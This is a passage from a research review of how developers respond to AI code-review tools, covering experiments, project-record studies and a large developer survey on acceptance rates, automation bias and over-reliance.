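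Each developer reviewed code under up to three conditions, with a different program each time. In one, they received only the code. In another, they also received a review from ChatGPT, using GPT-4, and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they received a review that listed every problem the researchers had added to the program. The researchers had written this review and had ChatGPT reword it, but told the developers that a tool had generated it. The developers completed 24 reviews in each condition.

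| | No automated review | GPT-4 review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems listed in the review supplied | None | 8.8 | 4.0 |
| Listed problems that developers kept | None | 7.1 | 4.0 |
| Problems in the developer's final review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Added problems found (median) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Time taken (mean) | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Confidence in the review, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

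Developers given the ChatGPT (GPT-4) review reported more problems overall, but no more of the ones the researchers had added to the code. To find out whether the extra problems were important, Tufano and colleagues asked two outside developers to rate severity from 1 to 3. The added problems averaged 2.2, other problems that people found unaided averaged 1.8, and other problems from ChatGPT averaged 1.6. One of ChatGPT's minor comments suggested that a method might benefit from more explanatory comments. ChatGPT missed an error in a number converter that used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers.

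The GPT-4 reviews therefore helped with low-severity problems and made no detectable difference to high-severity ones. "High-severity" is a loose label because it refers to the added problems as a group, most of which concerned maintainability. The two raters' agreement was also modest, although they gave opposite ratings (1 and 3) to only 5% of the problems.

The automated reviews saved no time. Average times were higher with them, but not significantly so in statistical terms. Developers given the complete review spent an average of 17 minutes reading and writing comments, compared with 12 minutes for those who wrote their reviews from scratch. Every comment in the complete review was correct, but the developers didn't know that and still had to check.

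### Whether the developers stopped searching

Tufano and colleagues conclude that developers concentrated on the lines the automated review had marked. As a group, the developers commented on 484 different lines without an automated review, 371 with the GPT-4 review, and 407 with the complete review. Individual reviews didn't clearly cover fewer lines, but people who started from the same automated review tended to comment on the same places. Teams ask for two human reviewers partly so that they notice different things, and may lose some of that benefit if both start from the AI comments.

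On average, developers with no automated review reported 7.7 problems. Those with the GPT-4 review added 4.7 of their own to the ones they kept, and those with the complete review added 5.6. Some drop was inevitable, because the automated reviews had already listed problems that people would otherwise have found.

This seems to explain nearly all of the drop for the complete review. Each program had four added problems on average, and people working unaided typically found half of them. About two of their 7.7 problems were therefore ones the complete review would have listed. Subtracting those leaves 5.7, almost the same as 5.6. Even a full list of the added problems does not seem to have stopped people from finding others.

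The GPT-4 review is harder to interpret. It listed 42% of the added problems on average, while people working unaided found about 50%. If developers had kept everything correct in the GPT-4 review and searched the code as well as they did unaided, and if ChatGPT's misses were unrelated to theirs, they would have found about:

42% + (58% × 50%) = 71%

They actually found 50%. Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to ChatGPT missing problems and developers searching less after reading its review. But people and ChatGPT may also have found mostly the same problems. If developers would have found everything ChatGPT found without its review, we would expect them to find 50% even with a full search. Yang and colleagues' later results on real bugs suggest at least some overlap, since agents did worse on bugs that human reviewers had missed.

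The experiment is also too small to rule out a considerable effect in either direction. The researchers estimated that the odds of finding an added problem were almost identical with and without the GPT-4 review, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about half the odds to about double. For a problem that people find half the time unaided, the interval corresponds to a 33% to 66% chance of finding it with the review. The evidence for omission errors is therefore suggestive, and weaker than in the flight simulator.

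### What keeping 89% of the findings means

Tufano and colleagues report that developers kept an average of 89% of the problems in the GPT-4 reviews. They also report averages of 7.1 problems kept out of 8.8, which gives 81%. They don't explain the difference, but it could arise if they averaged the percentages from each review, because a review with two comments would then count as much as one with 14.

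A high acceptance rate is appropriate if most of the findings are correct, so neither figure shows over-trust by itself. Suppose a tool posts ten findings and nine are right. A careful developer who rejects only the wrong one keeps 90%, and so does a careless developer who deletes one at random and usually keeps the wrong one. To measure over-trust, Tufano and colleagues would have needed to record which of ChatGPT's findings were wrong and how many of the wrong ones people kept.

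The complete review makes the same point. Developers kept practically everything in it, and they were right to, because it contained no mistakes.

Keeping a doubtful comment also had few consequences for the developers. In a real project, such a comment takes up the code author's time and may start an argument, but the experiment had no author to respond. Some developers may have kept a comment because it seemed harmless, without being convinced that it was right.

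The tool, ChatGPT, belongs to an older generation. It was given the whole program and a one-sentence request for a detailed review, and it missed more than half of the added problems. Current agents can search a repository and run code, and they find a larger share of much harder bugs, so the result for high-severity problems may well be different with them.

The results on time may last longer, since the complete review imitated a far better tool and still saved no time. But the developers used it for only one session. Someone who has seen a tool be right for months will probably check it less, which would save time but also make its occasional mistakes more dangerous.

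Tufano and colleagues recommend that people inspect the code first and read the automated review afterwards. This is sensible because the tool then can't influence the initial search. However, their experiment didn't test this order, since nobody in its three conditions saw an automated review after finishing their own.

### How a comment affects the next reviewer

Reviewers influenced one another before AI tools arrived, because later reviewers of a pull request can see earlier comments. *Primers or Reminders?* (Spadini et al., 2020) tested whether such a comment distorts the next person's review. Its 85 participants, 57 of them practitioners and the rest students, each did one review of Java code. Some could see an earlier comment about a bug, and the code contained another bug of the same type.

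When the comment concerned a type of bug that reviewers don't normally look for, people who saw it were more likely to find the second bug of that type. It made no detectable difference when it concerned a type that they would have looked for anyway. It also didn't make them less likely to find other types of bug.

At the invented shop, an AI comment that the invoice page never checks who owns an invoice could prompt the next reviewer to check the order page for the same bug. Acceptance rates don't measure this benefit, because the tool never mentioned the bug on the order page.

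The result seems to conflict with Tufano and colleagues' finding that an automated review narrows people's attention. The difference may come from how many comments the participants received. A list of nine problems spread across a program can look like a finished review, so a reader may feel less need to search the rest, whereas a single comment suggests one thing to look for. No experiment has compared a short list with a long one, so this is only a guess. Spadini and colleagues used a comment about a real bug, so their experiment didn't test what happens when the earlier reviewer is wrong.

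### CriticGPT and its human editors

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese and colleagues, OpenAI, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family trained to point out mistakes in code that ChatGPT had written. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into some of the code and recorded them, so the researchers knew what a good critique should mention. The researchers compared critiques from contractors working alone, from the model alone, and from contractors who started with the model's critique and could edit it.

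Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented problems. Other contractors preferred their critiques to those of unassisted people more than 60% of the time.

The contractors removed some of the model's false findings, which is direct evidence that people can correct this kind of mistake. But they didn't remove all of them, and McAleese and colleagues warn that an invented bug could lead people into mistakes they would otherwise have avoided. The contractors also barely increased the number of bugs caught, which is consistent with the GPT-4 reviews, where people found few of the added problems that ChatGPT had missed.

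CriticGPT is now mainly of historical interest, because it read short, self-contained answers without access to a repository. A false finding is easier to remove there than in a real project, where a finding may depend on code or settings outside the change.

### Explanations and trust

Explanations might help people judge a tool's findings. In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026) asked 34 people recruited online to accept or reject nine pull requests from a public collection of Python algorithms. About half of the participants worked as software developers. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, recommended a decision on each pull request.

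For three pull requests, participants saw only the recommendation. For another three, they also saw a list of reasons, about 320 words long. For the remaining three, they saw both, plus further explanations that appeared when they pointed at highlighted code. After each set, they answered questions about how much they trusted the system.

| | Recommendation only | With reasons | With reasons and linked explanations |
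|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, from 1 to 5 | 3.41 | 3.77 | 3.99 |
| Decisions that followed the AI | 68 of 102 (67%) | 91 of 102 (89%) | 79 of 102 (77%) |
| Average time per pull request | 164 seconds | 148 seconds | 166 seconds |

Participants said they trusted the system most when it gave the fullest explanations, but they followed it most often when it gave only the reasons. Trust was significantly higher with full explanations than with none, and agreement was significantly higher with reasons than with none. The drop in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance after correcting for the number of comparisons.

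Gao and colleagues suggest that detailed explanations give people more to disagree with. Participants had to write down why they accepted or rejected each change, and every response that questioned the AI's reasoning came from the condition with full explanations. One participant noticed that the model's argument seemed to contradict its recommendation and decided against it. Another followed the AI based "mainly on a gut feeling" but wanted to run the code first.

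This scepticism could only do harm in the experiment, because the AI's recommendation always matched the project's decision and every disagreement therefore counted as a mistake. Participants made 34 such mistakes with the recommendation alone, 11 with reasons and 23 with full explanations. Extra scrutiny might help if some recommendations were wrong, and Gao and colleagues propose testing that next.

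The experiment also had no condition without AI, so it can't show how many decisions the participants would have got right by themselves. A programming error made some pull requests appear more often in one condition than in another, so some of the differences between conditions may come from the pull requests themselves.

A team that wants to know whether it relies on a tool too much needs to look at developers' decisions and whether they were correct. Asking developers how much they trust the tool is easy, but people may follow one tool more often while saying that they trust another more.

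### Accepting a wrong fix

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest test so far of whether developers accept bad suggestions. Its 385 participants were asked to review a change that included a suggested fix, written in response to a reviewer's comment. They could accept or reject the fix, as developers can with the replacements that Copilot attaches to its comments.

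Some of the fixes were correct and some were not. The researchers also varied whether the surrounding code was simple or complex, and whether the fix was labeled as written by a human or an AI. They counted how often people accepted an incorrect fix, which they call over-compliance, and how often people rejected a correct one, which they call under-compliance.

Participants accepted incorrect fixes more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity.

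The incorrect fixes let this experiment measure commission errors, which most of the other code review experiments can't measure. The table compares the experiments.

| Experiment | Was the advice wrong by design? | What it can show about errors |
|---|---|---|
| Flight simulator | Sometimes | Omission and commission errors |
| Spadini and colleagues | No, the comment described a real bug | Whether a comment distracts people from other bugs |
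| Tufano and colleagues, GPT-4 review | No, and nobody counted ChatGPT's own mistakes | Omission errors, with a comparison group |
| Tufano and colleagues, complete review | No, every finding was correct | How people treat correct advice |
| CriticGPT | No, but the model invented some problems | How many false findings people remove |
| Gao and colleagues | No, every recommendation matched the project's decision | Correct advice that people reject |
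| Singh and colleagues | Sometimes | Wrong fixes that people accept and correct ones they reject |

The label had no effect, which suggests that accepting a wrong fix isn't always automation bias. If people accept a colleague's bad fix as readily as a tool's, the cause may be more general: the code is hard to follow, and accepting a fix takes less work than understanding the code. The result doesn't prove that labels never matter, but it doesn't support a policy of checking AI fixes carefully and accepting colleagues' fixes with little scrutiny.

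Teams would do well to check suggested fixes more carefully in complex code. A developer can easily reject the login check that an AI reviewer suggested for the shop's invoice page if they see at once that it ignores who owns the invoice. The same mistake would be much harder to spot if the ownership rules were spread over several functions. Yang and colleagues report that AI reviewers find fewer bugs in larger changes. Large changes are often complex too, so people may be most likely to accept a tool's mistakes in the changes where it performs worst.

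An experiment in education found that labelling advice as AI-generated can make experts' own judgements less accurate. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, which they attributed to either a human or an AI. When the suggested score was too harsh, the gap between the experts' own marks and an objective rating was 22% larger with the AI label than with the human label. When the suggested score was too lenient, the label made no clear difference.

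A harsh score resembles a false positive in code review, since in both cases the AI criticises work more than it deserves. Perhaps people are more reluctant to overrule an AI's criticism than its praise. But the result may not apply to code, because grading involves more judgement than deciding whether a page leaks other customers' orders, and a developer can often test a finding.

### Labels that say who wrote the code

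Several recent experiments instead used labels to tell reviewers that AI had written the code under review. These experiments show how people treat AI as an author rather than how far they trust an AI reviewer, but they can still show whether a warning label makes people more careful.

Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026), in *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, tracked the eyes of 32 practitioners as they reviewed four Python files. Some passages were labelled as generated by a fictional AI tool, although people had written all of the original code. Participants looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60% longer for one complex 25-line passage. But the distance their eyes jumped between points didn't change, which the researchers take to mean that they read no more thoroughly. In interviews, however, many participants said they had been more thorough with the labelled code.

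Khojah and colleagues planted faults in the files but didn't score whether anyone found them. The extra time may have helped, or people may have spent it rereading lines they already understood. An earlier experiment with 28 students gives some reason for optimism. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, found that participants who knew a model had written the code searched it more and did better at checking and repairing it. They also seemed to have a higher mental workload. They had to repair the code as well as judge it, which may have forced them to understand it better than a reviewer needs to.

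Labels saying who or what wrote the code can also affect people's opinion of it. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. It cites an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which 37 students accepted pull requests slightly less often when they were labelled as machine-written. The label referred to an automated repair tool from before large language models.

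In the largest experiment, *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft each reviewed four pieces of code. A randomly assigned note in each description said whether the author had used AI. The note had no detectable effect on how the engineers rated the code or its author. Almost all of the engineers (98%) used AI to write code themselves. That may explain the result, because a study at a Chinese technology company found that only reviewers who hadn't adopted AI marked down colleagues who used it.

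Engineers rated the same code as lower in quality, less readable and less secure when it was attributed to a junior developer instead of a principal engineer. Butler and colleagues measured ratings and the number of comments, so it is unclear whether the job title also affected how many of the planted bugs the engineers found.

Some of the models that Shahriar and colleagues tested had a similar bias and flagged more code when the prompt attributed it to a junior developer. If an AI reviewer and a human reviewer both see that the author is a junior developer, the job title may be part of the reason they agree that the code looks insecure. Their agreement is then weaker evidence of a real vulnerability than it appears.

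## Records of how developers respond to AI review comments

Project records show whether the code's author changed the code, marked an AI comment as resolved, argued with it or ignored it, and how long the pull request stayed open. They cover far more comments than experiments do, all from ordinary work. But usually nobody has independently checked which comments were correct, whereas in an experiment researchers can plant a wrong suggestion and see who accepts it. Reported acceptance rates for AI comments range from under 1% to 74%, in large part because studies define acceptance differently.

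### Comments that authors mark as resolved

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied the software division of Beko, a home appliance company. Beko had adopted a reviewer based on the open-source PR-Agent, running GPT-4. They examined 4,335 pull requests from three projects, 1,568 of which the tool had reviewed.

Partway through the study, Beko began requiring pull request authors to label every comment before merging. "Resolved" meant that the author had implemented the suggestion, "Won't fix" meant that the comment was faulty or impossible to implement, and "Closed" meant that the author hadn't implemented it for some other reason. Of 1,408 labelled AI comments on merged pull requests, authors marked 73.8% as "Resolved", 21.3% as "Won't fix" and the rest as "Closed". The "Resolved" share was 55% in one project and 90% in another.

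The 73.8% figure is probably too high. It amounts to about 1,039 comments marked "Resolved", but the researchers counted only 157 commits (saved sets of changes) after reviews: 88 between the tool's comments and the first human comment, and 69 after a human had commented. One commit can address several comments, but these would have had to address nearly seven each, and the tool left an average of only 3.65 comments per pull request. Unless the count missed many commits, some authors must have chosen "Resolved" without changing anything, which Cihan and colleagues acknowledge may have happened. Authors had to pick a label before merging, and some may have picked whichever was quickest.

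### Time to close a pull request

After Beko introduced the tool, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but the three projects differed considerably.

| Project | Time to close, before | Time to close, after | Human comments per pull request, before | Human comments per pull request, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 | 0.29 |
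| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 | 0.08 |
| AI services | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 | 0.49 |

The study had no comparison group, so the tool may not have caused these changes. For example, the paper notes that much of its data comes from the summer, when many developers were on holiday. If the tool did slow the work down, developers may have spent the extra time fixing real problems or dealing with wrong comments.

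Closing times fell on the management platform, but its human reviewers also nearly stopped commenting. Code authors may have been fixing problems before a colleague looked at the code, which would be a real saving. Or colleagues may have been leaving the search for problems to the tool, in which case the project saved time by reviewing less. Either explanation would fit the shorter closing times.

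### Changes to the code after a comment

Researchers can avoid relying on labels by comparing the code before and after a comment. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *BitsAI-CR*, use a simple version of this at ByteDance, the Chinese company that created TikTok. Their reviewer has over 12,000 weekly users. One model searches for violations of 219 rules, and a second model filters the results. The main measure of how developers respond is the "Outdated Rate":

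Outdated Rate = comments whose flagged lines later changed ÷ comments that developers saw

For Go code, the rate was 26.7%. It is easy to calculate, but it can be too low or too high because it depends only on whether the flagged line changes. Suppose the tool flags line 7 of the shop's order page because nothing checks who owns the order. If the developer adds a correct check after line 9, line 7 stays the same and the comment counts as ignored. The comment would count as a success if the developer only renamed a variable on line 7.

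*Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) also checked whether the change was related to the comment. The researchers collected 22,326 comments from 16 AI review tools that run on GitHub Actions, in 178 repositories. The main analysis covers 4,486 of these comments, from four tools and 51 repositories, because the researchers kept only comments that were in English, opened a discussion on a merged pull request, and had enough surrounding code to judge. They added 1,166 human comments from the same repositories and periods.

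One model identified which comments contained a specific problem or suggestion. A second compared the reviewed file with the merged version. A comment counted as "addressed" if the code's author had completely dealt with at least one of its specific points. On 150 comments that people had also labelled, the models correctly classified whether a comment had been addressed about 91% of the time.

By this standard, developers addressed 60.0% of the human comments. They addressed 0.9%, 4.2%, 6.5% and 19.2% of the comments from the four AI tools, or about 6% of all the AI comments combined. Many of the AI comments were too vague to act on, but developers addressed only 9.2% of even the specific ones.

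Nobody changed the file between the comment and the merge for about 80% of AI comments, compared with 8% of human comments. Part of the gap may arise because a human reviewer can withhold approval until the author responds, while an author can usually ignore a tool. People may also be more likely to comment when they want something changed, whereas some of these tools comment on every file. The gap therefore doesn't show that the AI comments were wrong ten times as often.

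### Suggested code that reaches the merged version

Zhong, Noei and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review*, studied newer tools, including Copilot, CodeRabbit and Claude Code. Their data covers 278,790 conversations about particular lines of code in 300 open-source projects, from 2022 to November 2025. They call a conversation "with related code changes" if a later change addresses at least one of its comments and remains in the code when the pull request merges.

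They use a stricter measure for comments that contain replacement code. A suggestion counts as "adopted" if a later commit changes the exact line, the new code is more like the suggestion than like the original, nobody reverses the change before the merge, and the pull request is merged. To compare two pieces of code, *f*₁ and *f*₂, they treat each as a set of terms and calculate:

similarity = number of terms in both ÷ number of terms in the larger set

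In the shop's invoice code, the faulty loop might begin `for i in range(len(items) - 1):`. An AI reviewer suggests `for i in range(len(items)):`, but the author rewrites the line as `for item in items:`. If only words and numbers count as terms, the author's line shares three terms with the original and three with the suggestion. Its similarity is 3/6 = 0.50 to the suggestion and 3/7 = 0.43 to the original, so the suggestion counts as adopted. If the author had left the loop alone and added the last item on a separate line, the suggestion would count as not adopted, even though the invoice would be correct.

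Developers adopted 16.6% of 88,011 AI suggestions and 56.5% of 25,673 human ones. They adopted AI suggestions about defects and about code improvement at nearly the same rate (16.7% and 16.8%).

To learn why developers did not adopt some AI suggestions, the researchers read 383 of them that had received replies. The suggested code was incorrect in 28.7%. In 24.0%, the developer had used a different fix, so the finding may well have been right. In another 11.2%, someone claimed to have fixed the problem but the researchers found no matching commit, which is another reason to doubt labels such as Beko's "Resolved".

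### What makes a response more likely

Sun, Kuang and colleagues trained a model to predict which specific comments developers would address, then measured how much each feature contributed to the predictions. One of the strongest features, apart from whether a person or a tool wrote the comment, was whether the tool commented on particular lines or on a whole file. Developers addressed more of the comments on particular lines. The table gives some other differences as shares of the specific AI comments.

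| Comparison | Addressed | Addressed |
|---|---|---|
| No code in the comment / more than about half code | 4.2% | 23.2% |
| Author with over 1,013 earlier commits / author with 30 or fewer | 3.3% | 16.1% |
| Review started automatically / started by a developer | 9.0% | 14.4% |
| GPT-3.5 models / GPT-4 models | 5.4% | 12.6% |

A comment that is mostly code often contains a solution the author can copy, so it takes less work to accept. One plausible explanation for the result for experienced authors is that they make fewer of the mistakes these tools find. Another is that they are quicker to dismiss a tool. Only 104 of the comments came from reviews that a developer had started, and the overall difference between these and automatic reviews could be due to chance.

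The features also occur together. The tool with the highest rate, an early open-source reviewer from CodeRabbit, commented on particular lines, had a detailed prompt and almost always ran on GPT-4. Any of these features, or the projects that used the tool, could explain its high rate. All of these tools are much older than current agents, so the comparisons are more useful than the rates.

A senior developer rejected the fix suggested in one of that tool's comments but accepted the finding. A test checked that a function returned fewer data points than it received, and the tool suggested also checking that the first and last times stayed exactly the same. The developer objected that rounding would make an exact comparison fail. The tool then proposed a version that allowed a small difference, and the developer added checks on the time range to the test.

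At ByteDance, the Outdated Rate varied with the type of problem. It was 41.4% for mistakes in converting or comparing data, 31.5% for spelling errors, 18.9% for faulty algorithms or business logic, and 11.5% for SQL injection. Spelling errors are easy to check and fix, which may explain why their rate was higher than that of some more serious problems. But ease can't be the whole explanation, because variable naming problems are also easy to fix and their rate was only 5.9%. The SQL injection figure is unreliable because such comments made up only 0.08% of the total. Three changed comments out of 26 would give the same rate, 11.54%.

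### Replies and silence

Developers sometimes reply to an AI reviewer's comments, and their replies can show what they thought of them. In *Is Agentic Code Review Helpful?*, Lin, Liang and colleagues (2026) analysed replies to the AI reviewer CodeRabbit in 239 open-source projects, from its release in September 2023 to September 2025. They used GPT-5.1 to sort the replies into three groups. A comment was "accepted" if the developer agreed with it or intended to act on it, such as by changing the code or opening an issue for later. It "triggered discussion" if the developer brought in another person. Otherwise it was "rejected".

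By these definitions, developers accepted 36.4% of the comments and rejected 56.3%. The other 7.3% led to a discussion. The accepted share rose by about half a percentage point a month. This suggests that the tool improved, though the projects using it may also have changed.

However, only 31,073 of CodeRabbit's 332,693 comments (9.3%) received a reply. Of all comments, 3.4% received an accepting reply and 5.3% a rejecting one. The 56.3% probably overstates how often developers reject CodeRabbit's comments, because developers who disagree have more reason to reply than those who agree and can simply fix the code. The "rejected" group is also broad, since the model was instructed to include replies that only asked CodeRabbit a question.

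### AI reviews of AI-written pull requests

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026), in *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, cite Atlassian's large-scale evaluation of its own reviewer, RovoDev, and the Beko and ByteDance studies as evidence that AI review is now used in practice. They count pull requests in which AI both wrote and reviewed the code, identifying the tools by their account names and the standard text they add to their work.

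Researchers found 248,641 pull requests on GitHub that AI had both written and reviewed, 8.8% of all the AI-written pull requests they identified. The same product wrote and reviewed the code in 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed it in 45,269, with some reviewed by both. The number rose from fewer than 100 in the first quarter of 2025 to roughly 80,000 in the third.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb found that Copilot posted an average of 2.35 comments on its own pull requests and 1.49 on those from other products, while Codex averaged about 0.9 on both. The difference for Copilot comes mainly from a minority of pull requests with many comments, and the researchers didn't match the two groups for size or programming language. The number of comments is also a poor guide to how strict a review is, because a reviewer can post ten remarks about style and miss a bug. The researchers did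 not measure whether anyone acted on the comments, and they can't tell how many of the pull requests a person also reviewed.

Zhong and colleagues found 928 conversations in which AI reviewed AI-written code, and in 94% of them an agent was reviewing its own work. After the AI's first comment, 30.9% of these conversations ended with a related code change, compared with 24.5% when a human wrote the code. The higher rate may not mean the comments were better, because a coding agent may revise its code automatically, without a person judging the comment to be right.

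### Why acceptance is not correctness

The table shows how much the definitions of acceptance differ.

| Study | What counts as acceptance | Out of | AI | Human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cihan and colleagues | The author labels the comment "Resolved" | Labelled comments on merged pull requests | 73.8% | Not measured |
| Sun, Xu and colleagues | The flagged lines later change | Comments on Go code that developers saw | 26.7% | Not measured |
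| Sun, Kuang and colleagues | The author deals with at least one specific point before the merge | English comments on merged pull requests | 0.9% to 19.2%, by tool | 60.0% |
| Zhong and colleagues | The merged line is closer to the suggestion than to the original | Comments with replacement code | 16.6% | 56.5% |
| Lin and colleagues | The developer's reply shows agreement or an intention to act | Comments with a reply | 36.4% | Not measured |

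None of these measures is the same as precision. Suppose a share *P* of a tool's comments is correct. Developers act on a share *a* of the correct comments and a share *b* of the wrong ones. The acceptance rate is then:

*P* × *a* + (1 − *P*) × *b*

The 16.6% acceptance rate in Zhong and colleagues' study could come from a tool whose comments are mostly correct or from one whose comments are mostly wrong. If 80% of the comments were correct and developers acted on 20% of the correct ones and 3% of the wrong ones, acceptance would be 16.6%. It would also be 16.6% if only 20% of the comments were correct and developers acted on 70% of the correct ones and 3.25% of the wrong ones. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check whether the comments are correct.

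ByteDance checked whether comments were correct, and precision peaked at 75.0%. If this figure and the Outdated Rate of 26.7% applied to the same comments, at least 48% of all comments would have been correct without anyone changing the flagged lines. The two figures probably come from different samples, so this is a rough estimate, but it suggests that developers don't act on many correct comments.

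Lin and colleagues' results support the same conclusion. In 42.0% of the rejections, the comment was valid but conflicted with a deliberate choice or a preference. In another 43.3%, the developer's reply indicated a false positive, and the researchers generally relied on the developer's word for this. In one case, CodeRabbit warned that a page could keep requesting more data forever, and the developer answered that the server decides when to stop. That is a good answer if the server works as described, but developers can be mistaken. The Google developers who kept disputing a correct warning about text formatting presumably believed they were right.

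Developers can also accept a wrong fix. If the developer who wrote the shop's invoice page applied the inadequate login check, the suggestion would count as accepted under almost any of these definitions.

### Effective false positives

Google's count of "effective false positives" is meant to measure how developers respond to warnings, so it includes correct warnings that they ignored. By this standard, all comments that developers at Beko marked "Won't fix" or "Closed" were effective false positives, even though "Closed" was meant for comments that weren't faulty.

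A warning that nobody acts on takes up attention and improves nothing. At Beko, the number of comments that authors declined was about 36% of the number they marked "Resolved", well over the 10% limit at which Google switched off a Tricorder analyser. The two figures aren't directly comparable, though, because Beko's labels were compulsory and Google's clicks were voluntary.

ByteDance similarly removes rules whose comments are usually correct but rarely lead to changes. This policy makes sense for comments about naming, which developers may reasonably ignore. Applied automatically, however, it would remove the SQL injection rules long before the spelling rules. A team that removes rules this way should exempt those that cover serious harm and find out why developers ignore their comments. It should also tell reviewers which rules it has switched off, because a clean report doesn't rule out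 the problems those rules cover.

### After the merge

None of these measures would reveal a bug that an accepted suggestion introduced. Zhong and colleagues check whether anyone reversed a suggestion before the merge, but a faulty fix may not cause problems until months later.

Researchers measured how 5,518 AI suggestions and 3,467 human ones changed the code after developers adopted them. One measure, cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a program, so each added "if" statement raises it. A file's total complexity rose by an average of 0.044 after an AI suggestion and fell by an average of 0.063 after a human one. AI suggestions also added more code, an average of 0.24 lines compared with 0.09 for human suggestions.

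These differences are small, and greater complexity isn't necessarily worse. The ownership check that the order page needs would add a path through the code, and so would a check for an error that can't happen. Zhong and colleagues say their measures don't capture security vulnerabilities or how likely the code is to fail.

Selvanayagam and Ghaleb propose linking AI reviews to later commits, test results and reverts (changes that undo earlier ones). They also propose treating acceptance as "a response signal rather than a measure of precision". Researchers could also start from later bug fixes and trace the faulty lines back to the suggestions they came from, much as CRBugBench traces bugs to pull requests. They would need to do the same for human suggestions, since some of these also cause bugs.

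## Surveys and interviews with reviewers

Project records can't show whether a developer who acted on an AI comment checked it first or simply trusted it, so researchers have used surveys and interviews to find out. These can reveal doubts and habits that GitHub doesn't record, though people can only report what they noticed.

Newman and colleagues ran the largest of these surveys, at a large multinational software company. They first interviewed 24 developers for 50 minutes each, most of them among the busiest reviewers in two big repositories. They then emailed 28,130 people, chosen at random from those who had recently commented on code. Between July 29 and August 21, 2026, 2,590 people answered at least the opening questions, a response rate of 9%, or 6% counting only completed surveys.

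Each respondent saw only some of the questions. About 1,000 to 1,200 people answered most of those about AI comments, so random sampling error is only about three percentage points. The low response rate is a bigger concern, because people with strong feelings about AI review may have been more likely to reply. The researchers don't name the company, but all four worked at the time for Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub sells an AI reviewer.

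### How reviewers treat AI comments

Of 1,202 respondents, 89% said they had checked whether AI comments were valid or relevant, and 56% said they had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones. Only 4% said they mostly ignored AI comments. The table shows how many respondents said various problems occurred at least half the time.

| Problem | Share reporting it at least half the time |
|---|---|
| AI comments didn't catch all the important issues | 54% |
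| AI comments were too long or complex | 53% |
| They worried that their own review was insufficient after relying on AI | 46% |
| The code's author did not engage with AI comments | 45% |
| AI comments were inaccurate | 35% |
| AI feedback was difficult or slow to verify | 28% |

The 89% is a share of people, so it could include someone who checked only one comment in fifty. It also doesn't measure how well people checked. Suppose an AI reviewer suggests the login check for the shop's invoice page. One developer might read the two new lines and confirm that they work as written. Another might log in as one customer and request a different customer's invoice. Both have checked the suggestion, but only the second would discover that it leaves the vulnerability open.

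Similarly, the 35% depends on reviewers recognising wrong comments, and it doesn't mean that a third of AI comments are wrong. One interviewee had seen authors introduce problems by changing their code to follow AI comments that sounded reasonable but made no sense. Those authors presumably didn't consider the comments inaccurate at the time. Reviewers can also mistake correct comments for wrong ones, so the true frequency of inaccurate comments could be higher or lower than the answers suggest.

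Some AI comments reach the code's author before any person has judged them. Of 996 respondents who described how they used AI for review, 23% had let it post comments automatically without editing them, while 46% chose which comments to post and 39% edited comments first. One interviewee stopped his review agent from posting by itself after colleagues complained that it was too verbose. He now runs it privately and sorts through its findings.

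### Worry about over-reliance

The 46% who often worried about their own review may or may not have relied on AI too much. A worried reviewer might read the code again, while one with a strong automation bias might not worry because they feel the tool has already dealt with everything. A fall to 20% next year could mean that reviewers had become more careful or only more comfortable.

People may not notice their own automation bias. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), users may follow wrong advice because they overlook signs of an error or consider the system's judgement better than their own. In either case, they would have little to report in a survey.

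Research on everyday AI use also suggests that people misjudge how much they rely on it. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), people predicted on average that they would use AI for 33% of the tasks they were shown, but the actual rate was 47%. The gap was larger for easy tasks. The experiment didn't involve code review or measure how well people check AI's work, but it is a reason to doubt developers' estimates of their own reliance. In the eye-tracking experiment by Khojah and colleagues, many participants said they had read AI-labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements didn't show it.

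Respondents had found ways to deal with most of the other problems. To make AI comments more accurate, for example, 55% had used several passes or agents, and the same share had given the AI instructions specific to their team or repository. But Newman and colleagues report no helpful strategy for over-reliance. Some interviewees avoided review agents because they feared losing their understanding of the code. Another, who asked AI to explain changes to him, was still working out how to keep track of both the details and the overall picture.

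Some strategy may still work, since the researchers based the survey's options on the interviews and could easily have left out an effective method that no interviewee mentioned. But the strategies that make a tool more accurate won't necessarily reduce over-reliance and could even increase it, since people in laboratory experiments monitored a consistently reliable system less well.

### Better reviews without a lighter load

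Most respondents said AI had improved the quality of their reviewing (78%) and made them faster (68%), while 4% said the quality was worse and 11% said they were slower.

Developers who used AI more did not find it easier to keep up with the volume of reviews. Newman and colleagues tested four measures: whether people had used AI for review, whether they had seen AI comments on pull requests, and how often they did each. None was associated with less difficulty, and people who had used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty than those who hadn't.

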